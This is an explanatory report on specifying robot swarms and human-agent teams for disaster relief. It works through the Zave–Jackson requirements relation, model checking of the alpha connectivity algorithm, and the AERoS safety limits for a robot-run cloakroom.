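# Specifying robot swarms and human-agent teams for emergencies and disaster relief

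## What a specification is, and why groups and emergencies make it hard

A specification is a definitive description of what a system must do. Engineers use it to build the system and later to check it. There is no settled way to write one for a robot swarm or a human-agent team. A swarm is a large group of robots that act on local information, with no robot directing the whole. A human-agent team mixes people with machines or programs that make some decisions for themselves. Both have uses in emergencies. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, list research on drones that survey earthquake damage, map wildfires and deliver defibrillators, and their own system searches rivers for people in the water. Much of the difficulty in this kind of work starts because people want a result from the whole team, such as finding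 everyone soon, but an engineer can only program one drone at a time.

### Requirements, assumptions and specifications

Two software researchers, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, developed the standard account of how a specification relates to what people want. Zave traces it from their 1992 paper to its mature form in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (January 1997). She says its main lesson is that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing".

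A requirement is a condition people want to hold in the world, outside the machine. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains this with a lift. Passengers want the car to come to their floor, but the controller can only switch a motor and read some sensors. The switch is connected to the car's movement by facts about the shaft that hold whatever the controller does, and a statement of such a fact is an environment assumption. In Jackson's lift, the sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. A controller that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will therefore leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. The specification covers only what the controller can detect and do, which here is switching the motor off when the sensor comes on.

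Write W (for "world"; Jackson's own letter is E) for the assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The relation that has to hold is

$$W, S \vdash R$$

The turnstile symbol means that R follows logically from W and S alone. Jackson insists that this is an entailment, not an implication. The implication "if W and S, then R" would be one more claim about lifts, and it might be true for reasons nobody wrote down. Under entailment, every fact the argument needs has to appear in W, where somebody can check it. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler teach the relation to software students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula (*A reference model for requirements engineering*, 2023).

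Verification means checking whether the system meets S, by proof, simulation or test. Validation means checking whether S describes what people need, which requires examining W and R closely. Suppose the lift's brake wears and the car now coasts 12 inches. The controller still passes every test against its specification, but the car stops nearly four inches above the floor.

Assumptions about people are especially difficult. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to leave. Engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts, so the assumption is sometimes false. The paper uses "expectations" for assumptions that prescribe behaviour the machine cannot enforce, such as that a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator. Expectations need separate care, because the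 only way to make them true may be to write a procedure and get people to follow it.

### From one machine to many

With N agents, each following its own specification, the relation becomes

$$W, S_1, S_2, \ldots, S_N \vdash R$$

In a swarm of identical robots, the N specifications are N copies of one text. R is still a single condition on the whole group (a group-level property), while each S is a condition on one robot (an agent-level property). Van Lamsweerde describes how engineers usually get from one to the other. They start with goals that only several agents together can satisfy, and split them until each remaining goal is assigned to a single agent. Nothing guarantees that meeting all the resulting goals will meet the original ones. Robots 2 and 3 are also part of robot 1's environment, so adding a fourth robot changes the environment of the other three.

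A constructed example shows how this goes wrong. Three robots stand at the entrance to a corridor. Rooms A, B and C are one, two and three minutes away, and searching a room takes five minutes, however many robots are inside. Every room must be searched within ten minutes. The robots could do this by taking one room each, since the one that went straight to room C would finish at minute 8. But every robot follows the same rule: go to the nearest unsearched room and search it.

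All three robots search room A together and finish at minute 6. They then search room B, finishing at minute 12, and room C, finishing at minute 18. By the ten-minute deadline they have searched only one room, which a single robot could have done in the same time. Yet each robot has always obeyed its rule, and an engineer who read any one robot's log would find no fault in it.

The result depends on details that are easy to leave out. Without the deadline, the program would meet the requirement, because every room is eventually searched. It would also have passed if the robots had started at three different doors, so a test from scattered starting points would have missed the problem. One repair is to send each robot to the nearest unsearched room that no other robot has taken, but this requires W to include a way for each robot to learn what the others have taken. The rule also needs a tie-break,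 because if all three robots choose at the same instant, they will all find room A free. If the radio fails inside the building, the robots cannot learn which rooms are taken, and the original problem returns.

Roboticists met the same problem in real exploration. Constructor University's *multi robot teams cooperative mapping and exploration* describes the simplest method for several robots, in which they pool their maps and each heads for the nearest edge of the unknown area. More sophisticated versions try to keep them from heading for the same spot. Burgard, Moors and colleagues write in *Coordinated Multi-Robot Exploration* that the key problem of the field is choosing targets so that the robots explore different regions at the same time. Their earlier paper, *Collaborative multi-robot exploration* (2000), proposed that once one robot has a target, the area visible from that target should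 lose value for the others. In real-world trials and simulations, this cut exploration time significantly compared with earlier methods. The three-room failure can therefore be fixed, but only by someone who has noticed that the requirement applies to the group.

### Swarms, programmed fleets and human supervisors

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interactions and is not written into any single agent's program. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (2023) defines it as a global pattern resulting from local interactions "within a particular environment", which implies that the same robots may behave differently in another building.

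Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, give a simple example. Each robot has one sensor, which detects only whether another robot is in view. If so, the robot turns one way at full rate; if not, it turns the other way. With suitable settings the group ends up moving in a circle, though the rule doesn't mention one. An engineer could specify the rule in a line, but specifying the circle takes different terms (average speed, and how much the robots differ in their distance from the centre). The hard part is getting from the rule for each robot to the circle formed by the group.

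Vega and Nowzari also warn that researchers have never agreed on what "swarm" means. A common definition, a multi-agent system that cooperates on a group task, would include a basketball team. Their own checklist requires several similar agents that sense and act for themselves, interact locally, have no leader and produce a group behaviour that an observer can recognise. A flock of starlings meets these criteria, but a drone light show does not, because the drones do not choose their own actions and their control is not decentralised. Only four of the thirteen earlier definitions they examined contain every item on the checklist, which even excludes robots whose designers gave them the group's goal to work towards. That is probably too strict for rescue work, where buyers would normally want robots designed to pursue the group's goal.

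Decentralised swarms and centrally programmed fleets are still worth distinguishing, because the difficulty lies in different places. In a programmed fleet, somebody has written the group's behaviour down as a set of flight paths and can check them against the requirement before take-off. What can still go wrong is mostly in W (wind, positioning, radio). A swarm has no such written description of the group's behaviour, so some researchers model both the individual robots and the group. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, list a study of foraging robots in which each object needs three robots to carry it. The modellers described single robots and the whole swarm in one mathematical language. The field uses the word "swarm" loosely. Agrawal and colleagues apply it to their river drones, although firefighters mark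 the search area and the drones fly assigned patterns.

A person working with those drones can be in the loop, where they must approve each action, or on the loop, where they supervise and can intervene. When the vision software is confident enough that it has found someone in the water, a drone with little autonomy needs a person's confirmation before it starts tracking. One with wider permissions starts tracking at once, while the person confirms or refutes the sighting. People can change the permissions during the flight, so one mission may contain both arrangements. In the relation above, each arrangement adds an expectation to W that no drone can enforce. A human in the loop has to answer in time, and a human on the loop has to notice in time that they need to intervene.

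### A roadmap of what nobody could yet specify

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) discusses these problems alongside those of other autonomous systems. It came out of a September 2021 workshop held by the UK research programme Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, and *Communications of the ACM* published it in 2024. The paper contains no experiments, so its authority rests on the agreement of fifteen researchers, from fields including engineering, psychology and sociology, about what they did not know how to do. They sort systems into four classes, by whether there is one agent or several and whether people interact with the system.

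| Class of system | Domains | Open specification challenges |
|---|---|---|
| One autonomous agent | Automated driving; drones | Acceptable driving in machine-readable form; the actions of other road users; what a drone should do beyond the limits of its training |
| Several autonomous agents | Swarms | Behaviour that emerges as robots interact with each other and the environment |
| One agent assisting a person | Human–robot interaction; AI in healthcare | The robot's perception, reasoning and behaviour; inferring a person's mental state; "black box" models, their explanations and the role of pre-trained models |
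| Several agents collaborating with people | Emergencies and disaster relief | Collaboration between agents and different people; security where agencies collect, share and store large amounts of data |

Specifying a swarm is the general form of the three-room problem. Engineers can specify each robot in the conventional way, but the emergent behaviour determines how well the swarm performs. The authors want specifications for the whole swarm that could be used to develop, verify and monitor it.

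The two questions for the last class are how to specify collaboration with human agents who do not all behave alike, and how to specify security for shared data, which depends on trust between agencies as well as on encryption. Abeywickrama and colleagues add that an emergency specification must cover social, legal, ethical, empathic and cultural norms besides the system's functions.

Abeywickrama and colleagues point to three things that set emergencies apart: urgency, the variety of people and organisations involved, and "states of exception". They leave the last phrase undefined, but it presumably means times when ordinary rules give way, as when a fire engine passes a red light. Urgency adds a deadline to R, and in the three-room example the deadline alone turned success into failure. The variety of actors adds expectations to W about people the designers may never have met. Exceptions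 are worse because R itself may change while the robots are working.

The contrast with traffic is one of degree, since the same paper describes driving rules as full of exceptions and conflicts. It cites the British rule that an overtaking driver should move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. Emergencies seem special because designers have so little chance to settle these exceptions and conflicts beforehand, but most established processes for defining requirements assume that engineers can state them completely before the system goes into service.

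People easily underestimate how much a specification must state. The roadmap gives the example of a warehouse robot specified never to hit a wall. Software that tries to construct a controller automatically from that specification reports that none can exist, because the specification doesn't rule out walls that move and hit the robot. Someone has to add the assumption that walls stay still. No one would think to tell a human worker that, and in a collapsing building it may be false.

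### The nine cases

This report applies the relation to nine cases. Three are not emergencies, but they are included because they document a group-level problem unusually well. The first is a laboratory swarm that must stay connected. Its rules are short enough for model checking, which automatically explores every state of a model to see whether a stated property can fail. The second, from Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) in *AERoS*, is a cloakroom service run by a swarm, which moves the problem into a public place. The third is the loss of 427 drones from a centrally programmed fleet over Melbourne, which shows what happens when the problem lies in W.

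The other six cases concern rescue and firefighting. Search drones under a few supervisors show how much a specification can depend on human attention. A disaster-planning agent reverses the usual roles by giving instructions to people. In rescue competitions, a score serves as a substitute for the requirement. A firefighting drone has to follow norms that engineers have turned into machine-readable rules. Drone teams that take missions in plain language get part of their specification only when someone speaks or types it. In the last case, a drone team misses a casualty, which raises the possibility of a responsibility gap, a harm that no person can fittingly answer for.

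## A laboratory swarm that must stay connected

The alpha algorithm keeps a group of small robots together using short-range radio, without giving any robot the others' positions. Nembrini described it in a 2005 doctoral thesis at the University of the West of England, and it has since been studied on real robots, in simulation and in formal logic. Because each robot's rule is only four lines long, researchers could write the requirement that the swarm stay connected as a formula and check every possible run of a very small swarm against it.

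### The rule for one robot

Winfield, Sa and colleagues, in *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, describe the rule, which comes to this:

1. Drive straight ahead.
2. While driving, broadcast a short message at intervals and count the robots whose messages arrive. These are the neighbours, the robots within radio range.
3. If the count falls below a threshold, written α, turn through 180° and drive back.
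4. When the count recovers, turn in a random direction and return to step 1.

The random turn stops the swarm from collapsing inward, and a separate reflex steers robots around each other. The higher α is, the smaller and more tightly linked the swarm. The radio links also give the robots a communications network that moves with them.

In step 3, a robot that has turned back keeps driving in a straight line until its count recovers, however long that takes.

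### Turning "stays connected" into a formula

Temporal logic is ordinary logic with added operators for time. It treats a run of the swarm as an endless sequence of states, $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$, and evaluates each statement at a particular state. Two operators do most of the work:

- $\Box p$ ("always p") is true at a state if p is true there and at every later state.
- $\Diamond p$ ("eventually p") is true at a state if p is true there or at some later state.

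The order of the operators $\Diamond$ and $\Box$ matters. $\Diamond\Box p$ means that from some point on, p always holds. The weaker formula $\Box\Diamond p$ means that p keeps recurring forever but may fail in between.

Let $con_i$ mean that robot i has at least α neighbours. The property that Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, set out to check for N robots is

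$$\Box\Diamond\,con_1 \;\land\; \Box\Diamond\,con_2 \;\land\; \cdots \;\land\; \Box\Diamond\,con_N$$

In words, any robot that loses its connection to the swarm eventually regains it. Requiring permanent connection would be wrong, because alpha works by letting robots drift out of range and turn back.

Winfield and colleagues had earlier proposed $\Box\Diamond(con_1 \land \cdots \land con_N)$, which requires all the robots to be connected at the same moment, infinitely often. A swarm in which at least one robot is disconnected at every moment, but none permanently, satisfies the first formula and violates this one. Both formulas can be paraphrased in English as "the robots keep reconnecting". *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2015) gives a still looser paraphrase, "All robots shall eventually be connected".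 Taken literally, this requirement is met immediately if the robots start within range of each other, as they do in the model that Dixon's team built.

Even the stronger formula permits things a user might not want. A robot may be out of touch for an hour or a year, as long as it comes back. Anyone who cares about the length of the gap has to put a limit in the formula, for instance

$$\Box\,(con_i \lor \bigcirc con_i \lor \cdots \lor \bigcirc^{T} con_i)$$

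where $\bigcirc$ means "at the next step" and $\bigcirc^{T}$ means "T steps from now". Robot i is then never more than T steps away from being connected.

Both papers acknowledge that their formulas also allow the swarm to split. With α = 1, four robots that separate into two pairs and drive off in opposite directions satisfy both formulas for ever, because each robot still has a neighbour. This is possible because $con_i$ describes the surroundings of one robot, and joining N such statements with "and" does not produce a statement about the network. For the whole group to be connected, there must be a chain of radio links between any two robots, which no robot could confirm by counting its own neighbours. Neither formula mentions where the swarm goes, so two robots driving north side by side for ever would also satisfy both.

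Winfield and colleagues wrote the swarm itself in the same logic:

$$Swarm = Robot_1 \land \cdots \land Robot_N \land (\pi_1 \oplus \cdots \oplus \pi_N)$$

Here $\pi_i$ means that robot i acts at this step. They aimed to prove that *Swarm* implies the group property, which is the relation $W, S_1, \ldots, S_N \vdash R$ in other symbols. The last clause is meant to let exactly one robot act at a time. No robot's program contains this clause, so it is an environment assumption and belongs to W. However, the clause uses $\oplus$, "exclusive or", and a chain of these is usually read as true whenever an odd number of its terms are true, so three robots could act at once.

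### What the model checker found

Dixon's team placed the robots on a square grid whose edges wrap around. Each robot faces north, south, east or west, moves one square per step, and detects others in the eight squares around it. The team set α to 1 and checked the model with NuSMV, a model-checking program that returns "true" if every possible run satisfies the formula. If any run violates it, however unlikely, NuSMV returns "false" and prints a failing run.

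The model also needs an assumption about when each robot moves. Dixon and colleagues tried four such assumptions, with two robots on grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8 and three robots on 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 grids.

| Timing assumption | Two robots | Three robots | Where Dixon and colleagues put the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot may take any finite number of steps while the others wait | Fails | Fails | The model: one robot can take hundreds of steps before another moves |
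| Each robot moves once per round, in any order | Fails | Fails | The model: a robot can move twice before another reacts |
| Each robot moves once per round, in a fixed order | Fails | Fails | The model: a robot that loses contact must wait its turn |
| All robots move together | Holds | Fails | The algorithm |

In the failing run for three robots moving together, robots 1 and 2 drive north, one behind the other. Robot 3 starts beside robot 1 but faces south. After one step it is two squares behind robot 1 and out of range, so it turns and drives north. Robots 1 and 2 are still in range of each other, which satisfies the threshold, so neither turns back. All three robots move at the same speed, so the gap stays at two squares for ever, even though every robot has followed its rule exactly, as with the three rooms.

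Doubling the radio range made no difference, and swarms of two robots still passed while swarms of three still failed. Raising α to 2 made no difference either. In the failing run for that setting, all three robots end up driving north after turning back, each with too few neighbours and none due to turn again. The α experiment is a little hard to interpret because $con_i$ is defined using α, so raising the threshold both changed the robots' rule and made the requirement stricter.

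Nembrini already knew of this weakness and proposed an improved "beta" algorithm to deal with it. When a single link connects a robot or subgroup to the rest, that link can break without the others reacting. The weakness is slightly broader than this description, because in the run above robot 3 starts within range of both other robots and loses both links in one step. The case against the original algorithm is convincing. A robot that turns back behind others moving at its own speed stops falling behind but never gains on them, and a finer grid would not change that. Dixon and colleagues also proved that, when robots move together, a failing run that does not depend on the grid's wrapped edges carries over to every larger grid, and they reproduced the failures in simulation.

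The failures in the first three rows are more debatable. Dixon and colleagues set them aside because the real robots move at almost the same speed and check their radio several times per step, so robots on both sides of a broken link react at nearly the same moment. They had not expected the fully synchronised model to be the best match. Antuña and colleagues left that model out of their results because it lets two robots swap squares, which real robots cannot do. The two teams studied the same rule but discarded opposite timing assumptions, so they disagree about W. Dixon and colleagues are probably right for identical robots on a laboratory floor. On rubble, one robot might stall for a minute while the rest drive on, and the failures that Dixon and colleagues blamed on the model would look much more realistic.

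### Why the search stopped at three robots

On an n by n grid, a robot has n² possible positions and four headings, so k robots have up to $(4n^2)^k$ states. This exponential growth with the number of robots is called state explosion. For n = 5, each robot has 100 states, so three robots have up to a million and ten have up to 10²⁰. A computer that examined a billion states a second would need about 3,000 years to examine all 10²⁰.

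The models that Dixon's team used also record whether each robot is driving out or coming back, which doubles the number of states per robot. Three robots on a 5 × 5 grid then have 8 million states, and the largest case they list, on an 8 × 8 grid with extra variables for turn-taking, has 2.8 billion. When the robots moved together, the two-robot checks finished in under a second, while three robots on a 6 × 6 grid took more than an hour. Adding robots increases the number of states far more than enlarging the grid does. Expanding the grid from 5 × 5 to 10 × 10 multiplies the three-robot count by 64, but each robot added on the 5 × 5 grid multiplies the count by 200.

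Antuña and colleagues reduced the number of states by treating one robot as a fixed reference and recording the others relative to it. A swarm heading north then counts as the same state as that swarm rotated to head east. This raised the largest grid they could check with three robots from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16, and cut one check on a 6 × 6 grid from almost ten hours to seven minutes. But the reduction is only a factor of about 4n², the number of combinations of position and heading one robot can have on an n × n grid. Ten robots on a 5 × 5 grid would still have 10¹⁸ states.

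### Proofs for any number of robots

Dixon and colleagues concede that three robots are barely a swarm, but argue that very small groups are a harder test than large ones. So connectedness might still appear once there are enough robots, and checking larger swarms one size at a time could never rule this out.

Parameterised verification means checking whether a property holds for every swarm size N. Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that this is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can answer correctly for every system. Identical simple machines can together imitate a computer, with each machine holding one cell of the computer's memory. N machines can then run any program that needs no more than N cells, so checking whether something ever happens for some N amounts to checking whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Turing showed no algorithm can decide. According to *On Parameterized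 Verification Over Tree Topologies* (2026), even checking that nothing bad happens is undecidable for an arrangement as simple as a line of processes that communicate only by direct handshake.

Particular systems can still be tractable if they have a cutoff, which is a size c such that the property either holds for c robots and every larger swarm or fails for all of them. Only swarms of up to c robots then need checking. *Practical Livelock Analysis in Parameterized Unidirectional Rings* (2026) credits Emerson and Namjoshi with introducing cutoffs for processes arranged in rings. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) describes how designers can also use a cutoff to construct a system, by building a correct one of the cutoff size and obtaining one that is correct at any size. It also notes that, without such special structure, even verification is out of reach for all but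 the simplest models.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) showed in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* that Alpha has a cutoff. They modelled one robot exactly and replaced the others with a summary that records which states those robots occupy, but not how many are in each. The summary stays finite however large the swarm is. If the property holds in this reduced model, it holds for every swarm. If it fails, the summary may have caused the failure, so their program then looks for a cutoff by comparing the summary with swarms of increasing size, though this search may never end.

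For alpha on a 5 × 5 grid, the search found a cutoff of three in about nine minutes. Checking the three-robot swarm took another 15 seconds. The property held for two robots but failed for three, so it fails for every larger swarm too. Without the cutoff, checking larger swarms directly would soon have become impractical. The model has 177,243 states for three robots and about 10³⁴ for five, and the check on seven ran out of time.

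The proof is narrower than the headline result because the modelled robots have no collision avoidance and all start in one square. The paper also sets the threshold at two neighbours, but its results count a pair of robots as connected, so the effective threshold seems to be one. These details probably don't change the result for three robots, since Dixon's team found the same failure with collision avoidance and one robot per square.

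A more important limit is that "fails" still means at least one failing run exists. In the run that Kouvaros and Lomuscio describe, two robots set off east and one west. If each robot picked one of four headings at random, the chance that a single robot would start directly opposite all the others would be about one in five for three robots and one in 26,000 for ten. Other starting patterns fail too, so these are not alpha's failure rates. Someone buying a swarm of forty would want to know how often it breaks up, which can't be learned from a proof that it can break up.

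### Counting robots and estimating chances

Probabilistic model checking addresses that question by assigning a probability to each step and calculating how likely a property is to hold. In *Probabilistic Verification of an Ant-Based Swarming Algorithm*, Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt apply it to flying vehicles that search for a target at an unknown location, and suggest that the results could help people plan a deployment. Luckcuck and colleagues list a probabilistic model of alpha whose makers estimated the probabilities of moving between states and then compared the model with simulation. Such estimates become part of W, and they may be wrong if the floor or radio changes.

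These models are often combined with counting. Dixon and colleagues describe a study of foraging robots that ignores positions and records only how many robots are resting, searching and so on. If ten robots can each be in one of five modes, there are almost 10 million combinations when the robots are tracked separately, but only 1,001 when they are counted. For alpha, however, the robots' positions determine which of them can hear each other. A count can show that one robot is out of touch, but not whether it is the same robot every time, so it cannot distinguish a lost robot from a working swarm in which different robots lose contact at different times.

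### Which notation to use

Before any of these checks took place, NASA had considered which notation to use. It had proposed a swarm of small spacecraft, the Autonomous Nano Technology Swarm, to study the asteroid belt, and researchers on the project compared four formalisms for specifying it. Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP) describes components by the messages they exchange. The Weighted Synchronous Calculus of Communicating Systems adds weights, which can express priorities and probabilities. X-machines are state machines with a memory, and Unity Logic supports proofs about how a program's variables change. The researchers concluded that none was sufficient on its own and, according to Luckcuck and colleagues, advised blending them. Dixon and colleagues note that this work did not fully verify a swarm.

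Temporal logic has since become the usual way to state properties of autonomous robots, and the robots themselves are usually modelled as states and transitions. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025) found 65 papers that combine the two, and 58 of them used model checking.

Such models leave out much of the physics. In most of the runs that Dixon's team checked, a robot's step, its radio range and the distance at which it avoids others are all one square, whereas a real robot's step is usually much shorter than its radio range. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) instead uses hybrid automata, which combine separate modes with equations for continuous change. Its test case is a group of robots that come to flash their lights in unison. Each robot flashes and resets its clock when the clock reaches a limit, and every flash moves the other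 robots' clocks forward. Whether such a model can reach a given state is again undecidable in general, so the paper's tools calculate a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. The swarm is safe if the set contains no bad state, but a bad state in the set may be one that the swarm can't reach. The combined model also grows exponentially with the number of robots, so this more realistic method can handle even fewer of them.

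The timing assumption that divided the two alpha teams may be easier to remove. *Substrate-Timing-Independence for Meta-State Stability of Distributed Robotic Swarms* (2025) uses CSP to show that a swarm avoids faulty group states regardless of its hardware's timing. With such a proof, W no longer needs to include the timing assumption.

A careful specification can still describe the wrong property. RoboStar's *alpha algorithm* report checks requirements for a single robot running alpha, and a robot can meet all of them while its swarm becomes disconnected. *Towards a Formal Specification for Self-organized Shape Formation in Swarm Robotics* (Darra and Niazi, 2025) does give a condition for the group, under which a shape is complete when every robot has settled into it. But the paper's informal description includes the case where all the robots have settled and the shape still has gaps because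 there were too few of them. Under the formula, that shape would count as complete. The paper contains no proof or model checking, either of which might have exposed the mismatch.

Another approach is to check the swarm while it runs. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026), each agent repeatedly calculates where it could go next and compares the result with the other agents' calculations. With a check every half second, the onboard computer could in theory handle 3,968 agents, though radio capacity would become a problem long before the swarm reached that size. This approach works because a collision course can be detected in a finite time. No finite period of monitoring can establish a violation of $\Box\Diamond\,con_i$, since a robot that has been missing all day might still return tomorrow. If the formula includes the limit of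 T steps, a monitor can report the failure as soon as a robot has been out of touch for T + 1 steps in a row.

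## A robot swarm that runs a public cloakroom

Unlike the alpha swarm, the swarm that Abeywickrama and colleagues describe has users. Its robots work in a public cloakroom, where they take in, store and return jackets at events with between 50 and 10,000 guests. The cloakroom is the case study for AERoS (assurance of emergent behaviour in autonomous robotic swarms), a process for building the argument that a swarm is safe. The paper sets numerical requirements for the whole swarm, so a reader can work out what meeting them would take.

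### Standards written for one robot

Robot safety standards mostly deal with one machine at a time. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, and ISO 10218 (2025 edition) covers industrial ones. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, describes these standards as evaluating what a robot does physically, such as how hard it can hit something and how it stops in an emergency. The AERoS paper objects that such standards do not address safety at the level of the swarm. For example, five robots could each pass every test and still block a fire exit by stopping side by side.

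*On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) explains why the gap is hard to close by extending the old approach. Most engineering fields treat an emergent property as a bug, but swarm designers can't simply remove it because it is what they are trying to produce. The paper's framework builds on *A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020), which proposed ten questions for engineers to answer before deployment. Several come in pairs, such as whether an individual robot can cause physical harm and whether the swarm's emergent behaviour can.

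Groups of drones are partly regulated. *CAP 722E* (2022), from Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, sets out what operators must show when they apply to fly a swarm of rotary-wing drones within sight, including how they will calculate the flight volume and the minimum crew. These requirements are for running a flight and wouldn't help with robots on a cloakroom floor.

### Six stages adapted from machine learning

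AERoS adapts AMLAS, guidance that the University of York published in 2021 for machine-learning components trained in advance on labelled examples. A swarm resembles a trained classifier in that nobody writes its behaviour line by line. AERoS keeps the six stages of AMLAS but treats emergence, rather than learning, as the source of difficulty.

1. **Scoping.** Engineers describe the robots, the room and the intended group behaviour. They list hazards, such as blocked paths, and derive safety requirements for the swarm.
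2. **Safety requirements.** They turn these into measurable limits and validate them.
3. **Data management.** They decide what information the robots may use and how tests will measure success. A box counts as delivered, for instance, only when all four of its feet are inside the delivery zone and no robot is touching it.
4. **Modelling the emergent behaviour.** They design the program for a single robot and test the behaviour that results when many robots run it.
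5. **Verification.** They check that behaviour against the limits from stage 2.
6. **Deployment.** They put the program on real robots and record where reality differs from the tests.

Each stage also produces part of the safety case, a structured argument that links the evidence to a safety claim. Engineers can return to an earlier stage whenever a later one exposes a problem.

Stage 4 contains the gap between agent-level and group-level properties. Under AERoS, a robot's rule can be designed by hand, copied from nature or evolved by computer, provided the swarm then passes its tests. AERoS therefore organises the evidence for a swarm but gives no way to derive the robot's rule from the group's requirement.

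### Limits for good days and bad days

A swarm will often have a few broken robots, so AERoS sets separate limits for operation without faults, with known faults ("graceful degradation") and in the worst case. The table gives three examples. The paper doesn't label every limit, so the wording is the only guide to which ones belong in the last column.

| Quantity | Faultless operation | With known faults | Worst case |
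|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact collisions in a day | Fewer than 1 | Increase of less than 0.1% | Fewer than 2 |
| Robots stationary outside the delivery site | Fewer than 10% | Increase of less than 10% in their number | Fewer than 20% |
| Times a robot comes within 2 m of a person, per 1,000 seconds | Fewer than 10 | Increase of less than 10% | Fewer than 20 |

The middle column applies when either 10% of the robots lose all communication or half the wheel motors fail on 50% of the robots. A robot counts as stationary once it hasn't moved for 10 seconds.

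Taken literally, the middle column allows almost no degradation. Fewer than one collision a day means zero, and any percentage increase on zero is still zero. Nine approaches to people can rise by less than 0.9, so the number stays at nine. A rise of under 10% in stationary robots allows one more only if at least 11 have already stopped, and the first column allows 11 stopped robots only in a swarm of 111 or more.

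The limits make more sense as averages over many days, which may be what the paper intends. But then the collision limit becomes very hard to test. Suppose a healthy swarm averages 0.5 high-impact collisions a day. Under the limit, a swarm with faults could average at most 0.5005. If collisions happen independently, telling those two rates apart would take about 16 million days of operation in each condition.

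The definition of a high-impact collision is also incomplete. V must exceed 0.5 metres per second, but the paper doesn't specify whether V is one robot's speed or the speed at which two robots approach each other. This affects its suggestion that designers might meet the collision limits by capping each robot's speed. A cap of 0.5 metres per second would rule out high-impact collisions by definition if V is one robot's speed, however often the robots bumped into each other, but if V is the speed of approach, two robots each moving at 0.3 metres per second could still have a high-impact collision head-on.

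Other limits apply to each robot separately. A robot must travel at less than 0.5 metres per second within 2 metres of a trained member of staff, and at less than 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest. Halving the speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter, and the specification also keeps robots under 3 kg and their loads under 2 kg. An engineer can check all this on one robot, provided the robot has data on where people are and which of them are staff. The specification addresses location by requiring the swarm to operate only where people carry devices that reveal their position. This is an assumption about the environment, though it is worded as a duty of the swarm, and it becomes false if a guest hands in a coat with the device in its pocket.

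Nothing in the table requires the robots to deliver a jacket. A swarm parked in the delivery site would meet the limits in the first two rows, because the rule about stationary robots applies only outside that site. AERoS measures usefulness separately in stage 3, with metrics such as the delivery rate, so engineers need to check safety and usefulness on the same runs.

### Ten robots or a hundred

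The paper writes some limits as totals for the swarm and others as percentages, and the two kinds behave differently as the swarm grows.

The limit of fewer than 10 approaches to people per 1,000 seconds applies to the whole swarm, so each robot is allowed fewer approaches as the swarm grows. In a swarm of 10, each robot must average under one approach per 1,000 seconds. In a swarm of 100, it must average under 0.1, or about one every three hours. If each robot's rate of approaches stays the same as the swarm grows, the same program may pass with 10 robots and fail with 100.

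The event's size matters too. If handing over a jacket brings a robot within 2 metres of the jacket's owner, the swarm can return at most nine jackets per 1,000 seconds. The last of 50 guests would wait about an hour and a half, and the last of 10,000 would wait nearly 13 days. A counter that keeps guests more than 2 metres from the robots would remove this limit, but the counter would then belong in W.

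Collisions increase faster than approaches as robots are added. Ten robots form 45 pairs that might collide, and 100 robots form 4,950. If every pair in the same room is equally likely to collide, 100 robots would have 110 times as many collisions as ten, but the limit stays at fewer than one a day.

A limit set as a percentage scales with the size of the swarm but is awkward for small swarms. If fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary, a swarm of 100 can have nine stationary robots and a swarm of 20 can have one. A swarm of 10 can have none, but adding an eleventh robot allows one to stop. A percentage also doesn't account for location, so nine stationary robots scattered among the shelves count the same as nine in front of the fire exit.

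Each trained person must monitor between 5 and 20 robots, and fewer than five robots may ask a trained person to intervene at once. If one person monitors a swarm of 20, up to four robots, or 20% of the swarm, may ask for help at once. In a swarm of five, four robots are 80%. For 100 robots, which need between 5 and 20 staff, the wording is ambiguous because the limit of four requests could apply to the whole swarm or to each person. If it applies to each person, five staff could face 20 requests at once.

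A robot that needs help has often stopped moving, so the limit on stationary robots affects how many can request help at once. In a swarm of 20, only one robot may be stationary outside the delivery site, so the allowance of four requests would rarely matter. Four robots can be stationary there together only if the swarm has at least 41. Every robot outside the delivery site must also move at least every 100 seconds. Somebody therefore has to reach a broken-down robot and move it within that time, which leaves 25 seconds per robot if one person has four to deal with. The specification depends on staff responding this quickly but does not state it.

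It is also unclear how a robot would know that four others were already asking. The feasible constraints listed in AERoS allow robots to read each other's data and share information with an operator's terminal only within 5 metres. A stranded robot in a large hall might not be able to ask at all.

### Where the numbers come from

Abeywickrama and colleagues based the requirements on the hazards, the metrics available for measuring them, and thresholds that are realistic for the system. The metrics and thresholds draw on earlier work with the same kind of robots at Bristol, so the thresholds are achievable. The paper presents them as examples and doesn't derive them from injury data or from a level of risk that the public has accepted.

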